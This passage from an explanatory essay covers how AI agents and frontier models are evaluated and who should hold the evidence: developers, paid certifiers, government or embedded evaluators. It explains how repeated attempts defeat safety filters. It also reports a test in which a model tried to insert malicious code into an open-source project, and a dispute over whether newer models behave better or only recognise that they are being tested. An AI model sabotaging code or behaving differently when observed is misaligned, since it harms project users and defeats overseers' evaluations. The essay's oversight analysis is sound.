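Fraudsters can make a fair record misleading even if the developer and the agent have done nothing wrong. During a pilot, few people know that the shop uses an agent, and nobody has had time to study it. After launch, someone may find a story about a missing parcel that persuades the agent to pay, then reuse and share it. Hundreds of requests within a week could then exploit a weakness that one customer in 10,000 would have triggered by accident.

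A confidence bound from the pilot doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because it assumes that later requests will resemble earlier ones. Attackers choose their requests based on what worked before. They can also try again after a failure, which gives them the same advantage as a developer who submits 20 versions. If a safety filter blocks 80 percent of malicious prompts, roughly Accenture's pass mark, someone who makes ten independent attempts with different prompts has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one through.

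The shop can pay testers to attack the agent before launch, and should let them adapt to the agent's answers as a fraudster would. The testers will still miss some attacks, so the shop also needs to limit how much money a successful attack can take. If 500 people each obtain a false refund of $90 before anyone notices, the shop loses $45,000. If it sends refunds to a clerk whenever the day's total is $2,000 above normal, one attack costs it about $2,000 a day at most. Genuine customers will sometimes wait longer for their refunds, especially after Christmas.

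### Who should hold and read the evidence?

In 2026 this became a political dispute over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, while the shop worries about refunds, but both have the same problem: the developer holds most of the evidence and gains if it is read favourably.

Even honest readers can disagree about the same evidence. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what followed a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic each replayed the records with other models. Anthropic found that its newer models began the attack in 0 to 13 percent of runs, compared with 83 percent for Mythos 5, and doubted that awareness of the test explained the difference. The institute found that newer Anthropic models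 mention being tested far more often, and thought it unclear whether they were better behaved or just more aware of the test. A deployment gate based on these results could pass or block the same model, depending on who interprets them.

Developers have practical reasons to keep the evidence. They have the logs, they understand the systems, and their users never agreed to let strangers read their conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the best data for their method are available only to developers. Without the logs, outsiders can make only a rough check. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. With the public data, they correctly identified the better of two models about 64 percent of the time.

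The case against leaving evaluation to developers is that they choose what others see. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive on the company's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Outside evaluators also need the developer's consent to get access. Brinsa cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK institute access beforehand, the first time it had done so with a frontier model. Anthropic hasn't explained why, and the reason may not have been entirely its own.

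**Paid certifiers** could bring specialist skills and grow with demand, as financial auditors have. Two of the three main bills in Congress, the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, rely on independent verification organisations, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

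That condition removes the crudest conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Developers could also try several certifiers and hide the failures. If five certifiers each had an independent 16 percent chance of passing a weak agent, a developer that tried all five would have a 58 percent chance of getting at least one certificate. A public register of every assessment, including unfinished ones, would make failures much harder to hide.

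Legislators have considered this risk. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would have licensed and overseen the certifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would report every year on whether the certifiers were still independent of the industry.

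There may not be enough certifiers to choose from yet. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no independent private market for this work exists, so the government should start the work and gradually hand it over. Demand is about to rise anyway, because six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. But Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promise is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit.

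The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from December 2026, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and again before release. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argues in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "no industry gets to police itself", and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants outsiders to check the companies' work before models are widely used.

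There are also practical arguments for government assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* points out that only the government can use classified intelligence, which would help it judge whether a model could assist with a weapon.

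A government evaluator can come under political pressure, even though it has no contract to lose. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were reporting informally to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* gives the example of export restrictions on an Anthropic model, which the administration lifted without explaining the decision or what had changed. A developer can't prepare for an evaluator's standard it can't predict, and a favoured developer might pass too easily.

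The other worry is whether evaluators have enough capacity. The institute examined a framework in which the government must evaluate a model before release, but the developer may go ahead if the government misses a deadline. An understaffed evaluator would then let models through by running out of time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to come into force, according to Hashim and colleagues, by which time today's models will be long out of date.

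Private evaluators could also work inside the companies. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic has promised some of them permanent access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for access equal to an employee's, because a test of the finished model comes too late to prevent harm during development and doesn't show whether the company's own monitoring works. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in evaluators getting that access. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore what they find.

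Access and independence are separate problems, and the strongest arrangement would probably give an evaluator an insider's access and pay that the developer doesn't control. A government employee inside the company has both, as long as politicians don't interfere with the findings. A certifier could have both if a public body chose it and paid it from a levy on all developers.

The refund shop is in an easier position than a legislator. Requests arrive in its own mail system, payments leave its own account, and it loses money if the agent performs badly, so it can keep the record itself and show the developer a copy. Someone other than the manager who chose the agent should still grade the cases.
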